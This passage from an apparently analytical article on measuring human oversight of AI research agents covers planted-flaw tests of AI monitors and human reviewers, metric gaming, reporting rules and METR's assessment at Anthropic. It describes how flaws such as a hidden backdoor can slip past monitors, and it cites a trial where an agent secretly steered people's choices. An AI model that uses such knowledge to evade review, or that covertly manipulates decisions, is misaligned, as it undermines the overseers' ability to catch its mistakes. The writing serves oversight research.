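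Outsiders can learn more about human contact from OpenAI's intervention figures, but a task with one correction in its first minute counts the same as one with ten corrections spread over a day. If OpenAI added the time of each intervention, readers could see how long agents worked before they needed help. The company's November update also covers how researchers allocate their time, which would help readers judge how much they spend on supervision.

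### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues object to volume measures in general, including lines of code, the share of code that AI writes and agent-workdays. They argue that these measures have reached their limit or soon will, and that they may have little to do with research progress. In the 88-hour Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens, which by their estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

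The objection is strongest for shares. Once AI writes over 90% of a company's code, that figure can't rise much further, however much more people delegate. Agent-workdays have no such ceiling, but a ratio of 500 to 1 would not necessarily mean ten times as much delegation as 50 to 1. The longest gap between human inputs could also reach a practical limit if every researcher already leaves agents running from Friday at 18:30 to Monday at 08:30. That gap would stay at 62 hours even if people handed over decisions that were much more important.

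Pistillo and colleagues would rather measure whether review works. Testers would plant flaws in agents' work, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories in the US must analyse samples whose contents the testers know but the laboratory does not.

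Suppose a test contains 100 planted flaws. The monitors flag 80, and people correctly identify 60 of those. Ordinary code review catches 5 of the 20 that the monitors missed, bringing the total to 65 caught and 35 missed. A company that published only the monitors' 80% detection rate would leave out the 20 flaws that the monitors flagged but people dismissed or never opened.

Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but tests of the people who receive the monitors' alerts are much rarer. Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' records to test automatic reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous permission prompts is similar,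 but it tested paid participants, not the staff who review agents at the company.

Planted flaws would also help in deciding how often to check, because the best interval depends on how many mistakes each check finds, and that number isn't in the run logs. But a small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch all 30 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Reviewers who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, so the results probably overstate how much they normally catch. Testers also have to remove every planted flaw before it reaches a real training run.

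### Whether companies should have to report

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic argued against rules that prescribe particular ways of working with agents, such as requiring human approval of every action. It reasoned that compulsory approvals would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, because experienced users supervise in other ways. Anthropic later found that people approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives this argument some support.

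The argument is much weaker against compulsory reporting, because a company that has to publish the longest gap between human inputs can still let its researchers supervise agents however they like. Reporting the 14-hour figure from the overnight example wouldn't require anyone to get up at 01:30.

If newspapers or regulators treated every long gap as negligence, publishing the figures would give companies a reason to bring back the routine approvals that Anthropic objects to. Reporting rules should therefore not set a maximum gap, at least until there is better evidence about which gaps lead to harm. Definitions may also need to change as agents change, so the rules should not fix today's definitions for ten years.

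OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that the state require companies to report something similar to Anthropic's automation levels. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre to develop a reporting standard quickly, because companies currently choose what to disclose, when to disclose it and how to measure it. None of these proposals alone would reveal how long agents work between human contacts, but a standard that required automation levels could also require that figure.

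### How a company could game the figures

Companies may want to make runs look longer to impress customers and investors, or make the gaps between human contacts look shorter to reassure regulators. A company could use the overnight example for either purpose without changing the research.

The longest gap between human inputs would fall from 14 hours to one if the agent asked every hour for permission to save its notes and an employee on call clicked "yes" each time. Reporting a second figure that excludes approvals would expose this trick. It would not expose an employee who typed "continue" every hour, because those messages count as instructions. To detect that, an outsider would need to know what the messages said or how often the employee caught a planted flaw.

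Approvals of important decisions can be equally meaningless. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people and reporting how many are rejected.

A company could also split its runs by shortening the restart script's timer. A company that wanted to advertise endurance could instead present the whole night as one continuous run. Reporting the span, the number of restarts and the length of the longest process together makes both tricks easy to spot.

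A change in the mix of tasks is harder to notice. Suppose a company reports on 100 overnight chains of 14 hours each, so the median is 14 hours. The next quarter, it adds 300 five-minute requests to the report. The median drops to five minutes, although the overnight work has not changed. The share of agent time in long chains barely moves, from 100% to 98%, because those chains still account for 1,400 of the 1,425 agent-hours. The mix can change without any intent to mislead, as when more employees start using agents, so each report should give separate figures for each kind of work.

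### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars offer a precedent for compulsory reports on human intervention. Under rules that took effect in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing these cars on public roads to file annual disengagement reports. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The companies also had to report how many miles their cars drove in self-driving mode.

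Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, and the companies objected. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that this measure was a poor guide to whether a car was ready for the public. A mile on an empty suburban road counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Apple narrowed its criteria in 2018 to what it called important disengagements, and its reported disengagement rate fell sharply.

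The ranking could also reward the wrong behaviour, since a company looked worse if its test drivers took over at the first sign of trouble than if they waited to see what the car would do. Interventions per agent-hour have the same weakness, because a research team can lower its rate by watching less closely or by giving agents easier work.

In 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and stuck cars. AI companies could similarly report how often agents lost data, wasted more than a set amount of computing or acted outside their permissions. These reports would still depend on somebody noticing the event, so they would complement a report on human contact, not replace it.

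### What METR could check at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most extensive outside assessment so far of AI research inside a company. Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, from 12 August to 29 October.

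METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how long agents ran. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR used internal performance data, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders need to know about such choices for run lengths too, since the overnight example alone could mean anything from 2 to 14 hours.

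METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models during the assessment. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing went to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

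Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, but there are good reasons to think that judgement was independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Employees would probably also struggle to recall accurately how long their agents usually run alone, so a report on run length should rely on logs.

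Run lengths might be easier to check than research progress, because an evaluator mostly needs to know when each process ran and what started it, not what the research was about. The evaluator could pick jobs at random from the cluster scheduler's records, since the company's own list of runs may be incomplete, and trace each job back to the last human input using the linking procedure described earlier. If 60 randomly chosen chains all matched the company's figures, the true error rate would probably be below 5%. The evaluator could publish that result without revealing what any of the jobs were for. A company might still want to redact the number and size of its jobs, since competitors could use them to estimate how much computing it uses.

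Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would monitor measurements like those Anthropic published in September. Tracing a sample of chains would be a modest addition to that work.

### A one-page report form

The proposed form below describes a single chain, the night's work in the overnight example. A company with thousands of chains would fill in one form for each kind of work. It would report the percentiles and time-weighted shares recommended earlier instead of single durations, and would add how many chains started in the period and how many were still running at the end.

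| Line | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | A comparison of two learning-rate schedules; about 4 hours of skilled human work | Readers can see whether the next report covers similar tasks |
| Unit | One chain, from 18:30 to 08:30; ended by human input | "Run" could otherwise mean a turn, a process or a session |
| Human inputs | Request at 18:00, answer at 18:30, new instruction at 08:30 | Outsiders can recalculate the gaps |
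| Longest gap between human inputs | 14 hours | This is the main figure for oversight |
| Longest gap if passive looks count | 10 hours, after a glance at the loss curves at 22:30 | A glance can catch some mistakes but not others |
| Human approvals | None; the gap without approvals is also 14 hours | Trivial approvals could make the gap look shorter |
| Stops | One question from the agent at 18:20, before the chain began; no interruptions | A question from the agent is weak evidence that anyone was watching |
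| Longest single process | 2 hours | The 14-hour span doesn't show that the agent can work for 14 hours without a restart |
| Restarts | 6, all by a script with a two-hour timer | An agent that keeps quitting needs a different remedy from one that a timer cuts off |
| Agents and agent-hours | One agent, 14 agent-hours: 6 active and 8 waiting for training jobs | Parallel agents and slow jobs both inflate the total |
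| Automatic checks | None recorded | They can catch mistakes, but they are not human contact |
| Human review of the results | None recorded by 08:30 | A mistake can outlast the unattended interval |
| Test of reviewers with planted flaws | Not done | Without one, nobody knows how much a check by this team is worth |
| Gaps in the log | None; the log shows what started all seven processes | One missing record could split the chain or join two |
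| Outside check | None | Readers know that they are relying on the team's own account |
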